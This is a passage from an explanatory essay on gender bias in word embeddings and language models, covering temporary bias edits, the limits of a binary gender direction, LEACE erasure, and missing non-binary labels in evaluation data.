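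In these experiments, however, the successful edit applied only while the model was judging candidates and left its stored knowledge intact, so they don't show that removing gender permanently would work. The same model could later answer a question about nursing without the edit. When gender should play no part in a decision, a temporary edit answers most of the objection about lost knowledge and still provides the protection that Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted. It doesn't answer the objection about other clues to gender. To find out whether those clues still affect real decisions, an employer would have to know which applicants are women, so someone has to keep a record of applicants' gender even though the model is supposed to ignore it.

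### A line with two ends

Everything so far treats gender as a contrast between feminine and masculine. Many people are neither women nor men, or not only one of them, and a single line has no proper place for them. The midpoint doesn't represent them well, because "they", "person" and "carburettor" could all have a projection of zero for different reasons.

Two words that are each equally far from "she" and "he" can still differ in their distance from other words for people, such as "they". Suppose "he" is at (−1, 0), "she" is at (1, 0) and "they" is at (0, 3). A neutralised "nurse" at (0, 1) and a neutralised "engineer" at (0, −1) are each equally far from "he" and "she", but "nurse" is at distance 2 from "they" and "engineer" is at distance 4. Direct bias calculated with the usual pairs would not detect this difference, and hard debiasing with those pairs would not remove it.

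Klein and colleagues add that even the masculine and feminine ends may not be opposites. In their Dutch model, classifiers given only one coordinate recognised masculine words well on many coordinates and feminine words well on only a few. They take this as a sign that the model treats masculine as the default. The evidence is thin, because a weak classifier that labels most words masculine will recognise nearly all masculine words and few feminine ones, whatever the shape of the space.

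A defender of the gender direction can reply that it measures one contrast and is not a theory of gender. The contrast between "she" and "he" exists in the texts and corresponds to stereotypes that people report, and discrimination between women and men is worth measuring even if other kinds exist. LEACE also works with any number of labels and removes at most one direction fewer than the number of labels, so three gender labels would require removing at most two directions. Karvonen and Marks list the binary treatment of gender among their study's limitations and suggest extending their edit from single directions to larger subspaces.

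Erasing gender from embeddings requires labelled examples of every group, and so does measuring the gap between groups. The biographies have only two gender labels, so researchers who use them cannot compute how often a classifier fails to identify non-binary surgeons as surgeons, before or after erasure.
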